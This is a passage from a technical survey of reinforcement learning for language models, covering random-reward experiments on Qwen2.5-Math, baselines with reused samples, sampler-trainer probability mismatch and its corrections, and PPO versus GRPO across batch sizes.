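In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by one of the paper's co-authors, gives earlier figures of 15.8 and 24.6 points. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from training with random rewards.

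Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which would amplify whatever the model already did often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, and its answers with code were more often right. Under random and other uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in several ways, results varied more from run to run, with little or no improvement on average, according to the slides.

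Oertell, Zhan and colleagues replied by comparing four algorithms with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, a method that approximates the policy gradient by regression. Correct rewards raised accuracy under both. Under PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed accuracy considerably, but the direction varied. Under GRPO, accuracy rose with one random seed and fell with another.

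The result changes sign with the seed, so it is evidence of variance as much as of bias, and it undermines the idea that random rewards reliably help. The same work gives clearer evidence of bias in a problem with no language model. When two options had equal expected reward, GRPO drifted toward whichever was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE showed no such tendency. This matches the calculation above.

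The average success rate can drift slightly even with an unbiased estimator. In the one-parameter policy, a random update with mean zero and a small variance $v$ changes the expected success rate by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\,v$, which is positive if $p$ is below one half and negative if it is above. This change is proportional to the square of the step size, so halving the learning rate reduces it to a quarter per update.

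Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping caused the gains. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, groups of 16 and a clipping range of 0.2. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, the opposite of the control result in *Spurious Rewards*. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, so clipping did affect the policy in the expected direction. However, lower entropy did not reliably bring higher accuracy.

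They also calculate that the clipping correction is at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped term. This calculation compares average absolute sizes, so it doesn't rule out an effect from clipping. With random rewards, the unclipped term is noise that cancels over many samples, while the correction can have a consistent direction. If its direction were entirely consistent, the correction would add up to more than noise 17 times its size after about 300 independent answers, and a single batch in these runs contained about 2,000. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation, though accuracy varied a lot between runs in both studies.

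### Contamination and starting scores

Clipping could explain why the policy changes, but not why the change raises a test score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen models, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

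They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse. A later paper, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), traces the activation of memorized answers to particular layers of the network.

The size of the original gain is also in doubt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template substantially lowers the accuracy of Qwen base models, and that much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy Qwen2.5-Math-7B has without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most of them reported starting scores well below those in official releases or standardized evaluations.

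Chen and colleagues reject contamination as the explanation because a distilled Llama model also improved with random rewards. In a run without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. But they also say that both the model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so its improvement can't show that contamination is unnecessary. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated, did not gain as much, which suggests that contamination isn't enough on its own.

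They propose instead that stronger models benefit more because random rewards misdirect less of the credit due to right answers. In their analysis, a group with $n_c$ right answers out of $G$ loses $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ of credit on average. This equals the credit the right answers would have received from a correct reward, so they are left with zero credit on average, whether the model is strong or weak. The analysis can explain why training is steadier at high accuracy, but not why accuracy rises.

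*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of reward errors, describes a related experiment in which random rewards did not help. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO after flipping the rewards for a fixed share of the questions. With 40% flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. With 50% flipped, which leaves no signal on average, the model did not learn.

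The derivation and the two-option experiment both show that clipping biases the update. It is still unsettled how much clipping contributed to Qwen's gains on MATH-500. In an audit, training on random rewards is informative only if the auditor runs it with and without clipping, repeats it over several seeds, and evaluates the model on a test set it can't have memorized.

### Biases that random rewards cannot reveal

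A run that passes this test can still have a badly biased estimator. Dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves the average advantage at zero, because random rewards treat all answers in a group alike. Dividing by length leaves it at zero too:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)}{|y|}\right] = 0$$

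Both divisions multiply the signal by a weight, so a signal of zero stays zero, and the division that made forecasts overconfident in the calibration experiments would go undetected. One exception is division by length when a fixed baseline differs from the average random reward, because the average advantage is then not zero.

The same reasoning applies to CISPO and TIC-GRPO, whose weights don't depend on the sign of the advantage, and even to a run that reuses old samples without importance ratios. PPO's clipping fails the test because it treats positive and negative advantages differently. Finding the other biases requires a reward with a known, nonzero gradient.

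### Baselines on old samples

When old samples are reused without importance ratios, the average score is generally no longer zero, so the baseline changes the average gradient as well as the variance. In the example at the start of this section, where the success rate has moved from 0.1 to 0.2, the uncorrected estimate with baseline $b$ averages $0.08 + 0.10\,b$. With full ratios, the average is 0.16 for every $b$. Token-level ratios also prevent the baseline from changing the average gradient, but only if they are not clipped or capped.

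Le Roux and colleagues show what the baseline does when the ratios are missing:

$$-b\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = b\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Training follows this gradient upward, so the policy moves away from the one that produced the samples when the baseline is positive and back toward it when the baseline is negative.

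Wrong answers cause the most trouble when a batch is reused. Their share of the batch stays the same even as the model becomes less likely to produce them, so the uncorrected update keeps pushing their probability toward zero without limit, which can eventually wreck the model. With fresh samples, wrong answers appear less often as their probability falls, so the push against them fades.

Le Roux and colleagues' tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) gives answers with negative rewards a weight of $\min(\rho, 1)$, which shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to produce them. Answers with positive rewards get a weight of 1 whatever their ratio, so the policy learns rare right answers quickly. This deliberately biases the gradient, since the exact gradient would give those answers little weight. When Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with increasingly old samples, uncorrected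 REINFORCE got much worse and PPO stopped improving, while TOPR continued to improve. They found that the baseline still mattered because it set the balance between right and wrong answers in the data.

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) leaves importance ratios out of the update and adjusts only the baseline. It proves that the policy improves if the baseline is below the expected reward. Its experiments with a simple choice problem and with language models support emphasizing right answers more than wrong ones when the samples are old.

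When samples are reused without ratios, raising the baseline shifts the policy toward the more common right answer. Suppose the old policy gave one right answer 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise, and training continues on those samples with rewards of 0 and 1. If the policy can set each probability freely, a baseline of 0 leads to a 60% and 40% split between the right answers, the same proportions as in the samples. A baseline of 0.3 leads to 67.5% and 32.5%. Above about 0.44, the policy ends up giving only the more common right answer, and at 0.5, the expected reward, the guarantee of Arnal and colleagues no longer holds. GRPO's group mean equals that limit on average, so a run that reuses samples without ratios is safer with a somewhat lower baseline.

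## When the sampling engine and the training engine disagree

A run can be off-policy even if it makes only one update from each fresh batch, because most systems generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. An inference engine (the sampler), such as vLLM or SGLang, generates each answer one token at a time, using code built for speed. A training engine (the trainer), such as FSDP or Megatron, then processes the finished answer's tokens in parallel and computes the gradient. Even with identical weights, the two engines give the same token slightly different probabilities.

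### Rounding and expert routing

Both engines usually store numbers in BF16 (bfloat16), a 16-bit format with no value between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice, and rounding to BF16 each time, gives 1, but adding the two small numbers together first gives about 1.0078. The engines do such additions in different orders because they use different kernels (low-level GPU routines) and divide the work between GPUs differently.

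The differences are much larger in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer sends a token through only a few of its subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts a layer selects, and every later layer then receives a different input. In *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) loaded Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat into two engines and compared them at 6,000 positions in its answers. On average, the engines chose different experts in 3.7 of the 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. Their log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 for 9.9% of the candidate tokens, compared with 0.003% in a similar model without experts. Where the engines agreed in all 24 layers, the share was still 4.5%, possibly because they had chosen different experts earlier in the answer.

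### The factor missing from the gradient

The sampler draws answers from a distribution $\mu$, while the trainer computes their probabilities under $\pi_\theta$. As with old samples, each answer's contribution to the gradient needs an importance ratio, $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$. A run that treats the samples as on-policy omits this ratio. The omission doesn't show up in the usual logs because the ratio in the GRPO loss divides the trainer's current probability by the trainer's earlier probability, so it equals 1 at the first update on a batch regardless of $\mu$.

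To see the bias at a single token, suppose two tokens lead to equally good continuations, so the exact gradient for the choice between them is zero. The trainer gives one of them a probability of 0.50 and the sampler gives it 0.52. If the expected advantage at this point in the answer is $a$ and a single parameter controls the choice, the uncorrected update averages $(0.52 - 0.50)\,a = 0.02\,a$. This moves the trainer toward the sampler when the answer is going well ($a > 0$) and away from it when the answer is going badly ($a < 0$). *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this part of the update the drift. Subtracting the group mean doesn't remove it, because that makes the advantages average zero over the prompt but not at each point in an answer.

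Multiplying by the token's importance ratio removes the drift at that token. Another method, score centering, subtracts the sampler's average score at each point, so a constant advantage there has no effect on average. Martin Marek and Max Ryabinin found that centering worked best when the sampler used low-precision numbers but did worse than importance weighting when the sampler had old weights. Li and colleagues tried to explain why the best correction depends on the source of the mismatch.

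### Numerical discrepancy and policy lag

In asynchronous training, the sampler may also have older weights than the trainer. Li and colleagues separate this from rounding by computing a third probability, which the trainer gives the token when it uses the sampler's weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

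For example, suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50, while the trainer gives it 0.48 with the sampler's weights and 0.36 with its current weights. The total error in log probability is $-0.329$, of which $-0.288$ is policy lag and $-0.041$ is numerical discrepancy. The split is exact, but it requires an extra forward pass of the trainer with the sampler's weights.

Li and colleagues measured both parts, the numerical discrepancy and the policy lag, in 40-step runs on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. One sampler used 8-bit numbers (FP8) and received new weights after every step. Another used 16-bit numbers (BF16) but kept its initial weights for the whole run. The numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token with the FP8 sampler and below 0.001 with the BF16 sampler, whose policy lag grew about a hundredfold.

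A nearly constant discrepancy between the sampler and the trainer did little harm once score centering removed the drift. With the 8-bit sampler, Qwen3-0.6B reached 26.4% accuracy without correction and 46.5% with score centering, the same as with on-policy training. The remaining gradient bias was no larger than the noise, even though the sampler's and trainer's probabilities for long answers differed by a factor of about 7,000 ($e^{8.9}$). With the stale sampler, score centering reached only 12.2%.

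Which probability the code puts in the denominator of the ratio determines what the ratio can correct:

| Denominator | Corrects numerical discrepancy | Corrects policy lag |
|---|---|---|
| The sampler's probability | Yes | Yes |
| The trainer's probability at the sampler's weights | No | Yes |
| The trainer's probability just before the current batch | No | No |

In the stale setting, PPO with the last of these denominators ended at 0% accuracy with or without clipping.

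### The feedback loop under stale weights

Policy lag grows because the trainer moves, and a biased update can make it move further. As with wrong answers in a reused batch, the stale sampler keeps producing tokens that training has already made less likely, so later updates push them down again. Li and colleagues describe the loop with

$$\Delta_{k+1} = \Delta_k + \eta\,(g_k + b_k), \qquad b_k \approx -M\Delta_k$$

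where $\Delta_k$ is the total change in the weights since the sampler last received a copy, $\eta$ the learning rate, $g_k$ the on-policy gradient and $b_k$ the remaining bias. Along an eigenvector of the matrix $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the existing change by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is negative, the change feeds its own growth until the sampler receives new weights. With $\eta\lambda = -0.05$, for instance, an initial change would grow sevenfold in 40 steps.

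Two measurements on Qwen3-0.6B support this account. With score centering, the average lag at step 20 was $-0.66$ on tokens with negative advantage and $-0.37$ on tokens with positive advantage. With importance weighting, which cancels the bias at each token, the two groups had about the same lag. Li and colleagues also compared how far the two methods moved the weights at two learning rates. A constant bias would make the gap between the methods grow linearly with learning rate times steps, while the loop adds a quadratic term. The fit with the quadratic term explained 98.7% of the variation, and the linear fit explained 90%. The equation is a first-order approximation and stops applying after about step 20, when the lag under score centering becomes too large.

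Importance weighting breaks the loop only while the ratios stay moderate. On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size of the single-token ratios fell below half the batch at step 11, and from then on the trained model diverged from its on-policy counterpart. By step 40 its accuracy had fallen to 0.5%, from 33.4% before training. If the lags had been normally distributed, the effective sample size would have fallen below half the batch at step 14. The actual distribution had a heavier tail, so a few extreme tokens reduced the effective sample size sooner.

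If the log-ratios were normal, an effective sample size of one half would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.83 per token, and whole-answer ratios would already be useless at a much smaller per-token deviation. The threshold is based mainly on this one model.

### The discrepancy-lag correction

Li and colleagues' method, DLC, treats the two errors differently. At each step it does the following:

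1. The sampler records the log-probabilities of the sampled token and of its 128 most likely tokens.
2. The trainer computes the same log-probabilities at the sampler's weights, which gives the lag ratio for each token.
3. The update multiplies each score by its lag ratio, with PPO's clipping, and subtracts the sampler's average of this weighted score. The subtraction removes the drift caused by the numerical discrepancy.
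4. If the effective sample size of the lag ratios is below one half, the sampler receives the trainer's current weights.

The table gives accuracy after 40 steps with a stale sampler. The figures for the two smaller models are averages of three runs, and each figure for the 8-billion-parameter model comes from one run.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2% | 33.4% | 35.4% |
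| On-policy training | 46.5% | 57.6% | 55.3% |
| Score centering | 12.2% | 15.9% | 51.4% |
| Importance weighting, capped at 2 | 20.9% | 0.5% | 51.0% |
| Importance weighting with centering | 32.0% | not run | 51.8% |
| Importance weighting with new weights below one half | not run | 36.6% | 50.4% |
| DLC | 31.7% | 51.9% | 49.6% |

DLC had a clear advantage only on the middle model. Each DLC run on that model sent new weights once. This step was essential, as two of three runs without it fell below the untrained model's accuracy.

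On Qwen3-1.7B, a DLC step took 113 seconds, including about 19 seconds for a redundant calculation. On-policy training was more accurate and took 50 seconds per step, including 1.2 seconds to copy the weights to the sampler, so copying the weights after every step was the better choice in that setup. A correction for lag makes sense only in systems where waiting for fresh samples would leave expensive hardware idle.

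### Truncated and masked weights

Most other corrections multiply the gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, and limit how large that ratio can be. Truncated importance sampling lowers ratios above a cap to the cap, while masked importance sampling sets them to zero. With a cap of 2, a token with a ratio of 5 gets a weight of 2 under truncation and 0 under masking. A run can apply either rule to single tokens or to whole answers. Both rules lower variance but bring back some bias.

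Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested these methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They kept 1,460 MATH questions that the model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% training accuracy. Each batch had 64 questions with eight answers per question and supplied four updates. They used two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat, with BF16 throughout. Dr. GRPO peaked at 73% in VeRL and 84% in Oat, then collapsed. Token-level truncation reached 82% and 88% before it also collapsed. Only masking whole answers remained stable, but it learned slowly and reached at most 95%.

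Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, got a different result with Qwen3-4B-Base. Of the importance-weighting methods they tried, including token-level masking, only token-level truncation with a cap of 2 prevented collapse. This may be partly because their runs made one update per batch instead of four, but the two studies don't establish a general ranking of these methods.

Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap truncates the wrong tokens. Write $p$ for the trainer's probability of the sampled token, $q$ for the sampler's, and $d$ for the difference between their log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The ratio is then exactly

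$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{d}$$

In the mixture-of-experts model they measured, the spread of $d$ depended only weakly on the token's probability, so a given $d$ is about equally unusual for any token. But the same $d$ changes the ratio far more for unlikely tokens. Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), therefore limits $e^d$ instead of the ratio, which gives a cap of $1 + \lambda(1-p)$ on the ratio. With their default $\lambda = 2.3$:

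| Trainer's probability | Ratio when $d = 1$ | Ratio when $d = 3$ | Fixed cap | CIS cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.55 | 18.2 | 2 | 3.07 |
| 0.99 | 1.017 | 1.191 | 2 | 1.023 |

The fixed cap truncates the ordinary disagreement on the unlikely token but not the extreme one on the likely token. CIS truncates only the extreme one. In practice, it also keeps the cap far enough from 1 to avoid truncating rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities of very likely tokens.

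Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K for three epochs, with three random seeds per method. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. IcePop masks tokens with ratios outside a range, here 0.5 to 5.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Uncapped token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
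| Token truncation, cap 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Whole-answer masking | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS had the highest average on all three models, but it beat IcePop by less than one point on each, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.7. A separate experiment supports the argument about fixed caps more strongly. On the smallest model, a fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about the same share of tokens as CIS (4.3% against 3.8%), but the average score fell to 8.9, so the choice of tokens to truncate mattered a great deal. These runs allowed samples up to two weight versions old, so the ratios probably included some policy lag as well as numerical discrepancy.

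### FP16 instead of BF16

Qi and colleagues propose reducing the rounding error that causes the mismatch by switching from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format that uses three more bits for precision and three fewer for range. Just above 1, FP16 values are 0.001 apart, compared with 0.0078 for BF16. In the rounding example above, both orders of addition give the same result in FP16. When they scored the same model's answers in both engines, the mismatch in whole-answer log-probability was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

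FP16 can round small gradients to zero because of its narrower range. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large number before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by that number before the update. Common training frameworks already support it.

On the 1,460 MATH questions, an ordinary policy gradient with uncapped whole-answer importance ratios reached 99% training accuracy in FP16. It also scored 39% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 34% for the best BF16 method. Once both engines used FP16, the algorithms performed almost equally well. FP16 also improved stability in tests with a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture-of-experts model and OctoThinker-3B, a model derived from Llama.

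FP16 has another advantage over importance weights. The weights correct the gradient for the trainer's version of the policy, but users receive answers from an inference engine, and the best parameters for one may not be the best for the other. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap and suggest that it explains why whole-answer masking stopped at 95%. That method's higher variance could also explain some of the difference.

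### Lowering the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The sampler always had the current weights. The 4B model collapsed around step 300, when the mismatch between the engines also rose sharply. Its gradient norm had been growing, which the researchers interpret as a growing share of noise. A learning rate of $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small.

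For small steps, progress along the true gradient is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, while the damage from noise is proportional to $\eta^2$. Halving $\eta$ therefore halves the progress per step but cuts the noise damage to a quarter. The first-order effect of a bias is also proportional to $\eta$, so lowering the learning rate does not correct the direction of a biased update.

Zhang and colleagues use answer length to decide when to lower the learning rate, because a low rate from the start would waste the early, stable part of a run. In both models, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, around step 110 in the smaller model and step 90 in the larger. They prove that if the mismatch per token stays within a fixed limit, the gradient error grows at most with the square of answer length, so tripling the length raises the bound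 on the error ninefold.

Their schedule halves the learning rate at a fixed interval until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. The interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps the length surge took to appear. On the smaller model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, while 250 only delayed it. On the larger model, 160 worked better than 100 or 204. The factor of 1.8 comes from these two closely related models, so another model may need a different one. Combined with importance weights, the schedule stopped the collapse under token-level masking and raised accuracy further under token-level truncation.

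### Is precision or optimization the cause?

Qi and colleagues call floating-point precision the root cause of the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues call the mismatch an optimization problem.

Experiments that change only the precision show that it can cause training to collapse. Qi and colleagues kept the trainer in BF16 and raised the precision of the sampler. Training stayed stable longer, and with a 32-bit sampler it didn't collapse, though generating answers took nearly three times as long. Better samples probably don't explain this, because the untrained model scored about the same at all three precisions.

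Zhang and colleagues show that higher precision does not always prevent collapse. Their run collapsed in FP16 much as it had in BF16, and the learning-rate schedule stabilized it without a change in precision. The mismatch also depended on the learning rate, which would not happen if it came from a fixed rounding error.

Policy lag can't explain this result, because their sampler never had old weights. The mismatch must have grown while both engines had the same weights. Qi and colleagues saw the same growth before their BF16 runs collapsed. Li and colleagues found a nearly constant numerical discrepancy, but their runs lasted only 40 steps, with answers limited to 377 tokens, and could have ended well before the growth began. Zhang and colleagues' measure adds up the log-probabilities over a whole answer, so longer answers raise it even if the error per token stays the same. But the surge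 in length came about 200 steps before the collapse, so length alone doesn't explain the late rise in mismatch.

The two positions are compatible. Precision determines how large the rounding errors are, and training can move the weights to a region where the same rounding errors change the probabilities more. One could test this by saving checkpoints throughout a run and having both engines score the same answers with each checkpoint, in BF16 and in FP16. If the error per token rises over the run in both formats, the weights have become more sensitive to rounding.

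That test would not show whether the mismatch causes the collapse or merely accompanies it. To find out, one could repeat the collapsing run at the same learning rate with two engines whose outputs match bit for bit. If the run still collapses, the mismatch was not necessary for the collapse.

In mixture-of-experts models, the two engines can also route the same token to different experts. Higher precision makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Qi and colleagues found that FP16 helped with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, but in Yu and colleagues' runs it performed barely better than no correction. Yu and colleagues' uncorrected runs didn't collapse, so they provide little evidence about whether FP16 prevents collapse.

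### What to log

The first step is to check for bugs. The sampler must report probabilities from the distribution it drew from, after any temperature setting or restriction to the most likely tokens is applied. It should also pass token IDs to the trainer, because converting the text back to tokens can produce a different sequence. With identical weights, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's should average 1 over many tokens, and its logarithm should have a median near zero. Yu and colleagues found a median far from zero in their runs and traced it to an attention routine that mixed separate answers packed into the same sequence.

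| Quantity to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Gap between the engines' log-probabilities at the same weights, per token and per answer | A sustained rise |
| Effective sample size of single-token lag ratios | Below one half |
| Gradient length | Growth while the reward has leveled off |
| Average answer length | A threefold rise within a few steps |
| Share of tokens or answers truncated or masked | Most of the batch |

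The largest single disagreement in a batch is a poor warning sign. In Yu and colleagues' runs on the smallest model, the largest log-ratio was typically 9.5 without correction and 27 with CIS, yet the CIS runs earned a higher reward. Qi and colleagues did find extreme disagreements before collapse, with one engine giving a token a probability near 1 and the other near 0. A rising number of such tokens is therefore more informative than the maximum. A jump in answer length doesn't prove there is trouble either, because longer answers can be better.

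When the sampler is stale, all measurements on the training samples can miss a collapse. In the DLC runs that collapsed without new weights, the model still looked close to its on-policy counterpart on text from the stale sampler, but in its own answers it had shifted to tokens that the initial model almost never used. Li and colleagues found that tokens with a probability below 0.001 under the initial model accounted for about 90% of the divergence from that model at the two collapses, and at most 14% before them. An asynchronous run therefore needs regular tests on answers generated with the trainer's current weights.

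## Choosing between a critic and a group baseline at a given batch size

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage because a group's mean reward doesn't measure how well a partly written answer is going. A critic allows each token to have its own advantage, but it requires a second network and, depending on how the run uses its predictions, may add a bias that larger batches can't remove. The better choice therefore depends on the batch size.

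### How lambda mixes the reward with the critic's predictions

Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction just before token $t$, in an answer of $T$ tokens with final reward $R$. The cautious way to use the critic is as a baseline, with $R - V_t$ as the advantage. $V_t$ depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens, so even a bad critic leaves the gradient unbiased, though it may add noise.

The critic can also stand in for the reward. After the policy picks token $t$, the prediction changes from $V_t$ to $V_{t+1}$, and this change is itself an estimate of the token's advantage. Using a later prediction in place of the reward is called bootstrapping. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analyzed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, covers both uses and everything between them with a parameter $\lambda$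 from 0 to 1:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\,(V_{t+l+1} - V_{t+l}), \qquad V_{T+1} = R$$

Collecting terms shows the mixture:

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}\,V_{t+k} \;+\; \lambda^{T-t}R \;-\; V_t$$

The actual reward has weight $\lambda^{T-t}$, and the critic's later predictions share the rest. (The general formula also has a discount factor for delayed rewards, which language-model runs usually set to 1.)

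Take a three-token answer that turns out wrong:

| Token | Prediction before | Prediction after | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $-0.5$ | $-0.025$ | $+0.3$ |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | $-0.8$ | $-0.65$ | $-0.5$ |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 (the reward) | $-0.3$ | $-0.3$ | $-0.3$ |

If the predictions are right, the first token was a good choice with a true advantage of 0.3, and the second token spoiled the answer. With $\lambda = 0$, the first token gets an estimate of 0.3 every time. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets 0.5 when the answer succeeds, which happens 80% of the time, and $-0.5$ otherwise. The average is still 0.3, but the standard deviation is 0.4.

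Now suppose the critic is wrong, and answers that start with this token succeed only 40% of the time. The true advantage is $-0.1$, but with $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is still $+0.3$ in every sample, so training makes a bad token more likely, and a larger batch doesn't help. With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate averages the correct $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$. An error in the prediction before the token doesn't bias the estimate, because that prediction only acts as a baseline, but an error in the prediction after it does, unless the error is the same for every token the policy could have chosen.

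In the simulated robot tasks of Schulman and colleagues, values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. Such values mean something different in a long answer. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, the reward's weight 100 tokens before the end is about 0.006, so earlier tokens learn almost entirely from the critic. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, instead set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha T)$, which makes the reward's weight at the first token about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for any long answer:

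| $\alpha$ | Weight of the reward at the first token |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 |

The policy update must use the critic as it was before training on the current batch. Schulman and colleagues describe the extreme case if the critic is updated first: it fits the batch so closely that every change in prediction is zero, and the policy gradient vanishes.

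### Deriving the crossover batch size

Wei and colleagues derive a prediction about batch size from this tradeoff, using only each estimator's gradient alignment $c$, a cosine, and its noise scale $\nu$, a relative variance.

Write $\mu$ for the estimator's average and $B$ for the number of answers in a batch. The batch estimate is $\mu$ plus noise. The noise averages to zero, so the estimate's component along the true gradient averages $c\,\|\mu\|$. Noise does make the estimate longer, and its average squared length is $\|\mu\|^2(1+\nu/B)$. Dividing the average component by the square root of the average squared length gives the approximation

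$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\hat g_B,\,g)\right] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

It is accurate when the length of the batch gradient varies little from batch to batch.

When $B$ is far below $\nu$, the expected cosine is about $c\sqrt{B/\nu}$, so the estimator with the larger $c^2/\nu$ wins. When $B$ is far above $\nu$, the cosine approaches $c$ and cannot exceed it, so the better-aligned estimator wins. To find the batch size where PPO and GRPO are equal, square both expressions and set them equal:

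$$c_P^2\,(B+\nu_G) = c_G^2\,(B+\nu_P) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad B^\star = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2 - c_P^2}$$

where $P$ stands for PPO and $G$ for GRPO. If PPO has the lower alignment and $B^\star$ is positive, PPO is ahead below it and GRPO above it.

For illustration, invent $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$ for PPO, and $c = 0.98$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$ for GRPO. (GRPO's alignment is below 1 because dividing by the group's standard deviation reweights prompts.)

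| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 1,024 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 6,491 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 65,536 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

GRPO overtakes PPO at a batch size near 6,500. If PPO relies less on its critic, both its alignment and its noise scale should rise, say to 0.95 and 1,500. The crossover then moves to about 37,000, and even at 65,536 GRPO leads by only 0.951 to 0.939, a difference that would hardly be noticeable in a training run. With $\lambda = 1$ the critic is only a baseline, and PPO's alignment is essentially 1. If PPO's noise scale is also lower than GRPO's, there is no crossover, and the only remaining argument against the critic is the compute and memory it needs.

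### PPO and GRPO across batch sizes

Wei and colleagues tested the prediction in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods maximized the same objective and differed mainly in their advantage estimates.

| Setting | Policy | Length limit | Batch sizes | Updates | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated control tasks | Small network | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4 to 65,536 | 5,000 | 5 |
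| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B Base | 4,096 tokens | 4 to 4,096 | 800 | 3 |
| Terminal tasks | Qwen3.5-4B | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens | 128 to 2,048 | 200 | 1 |

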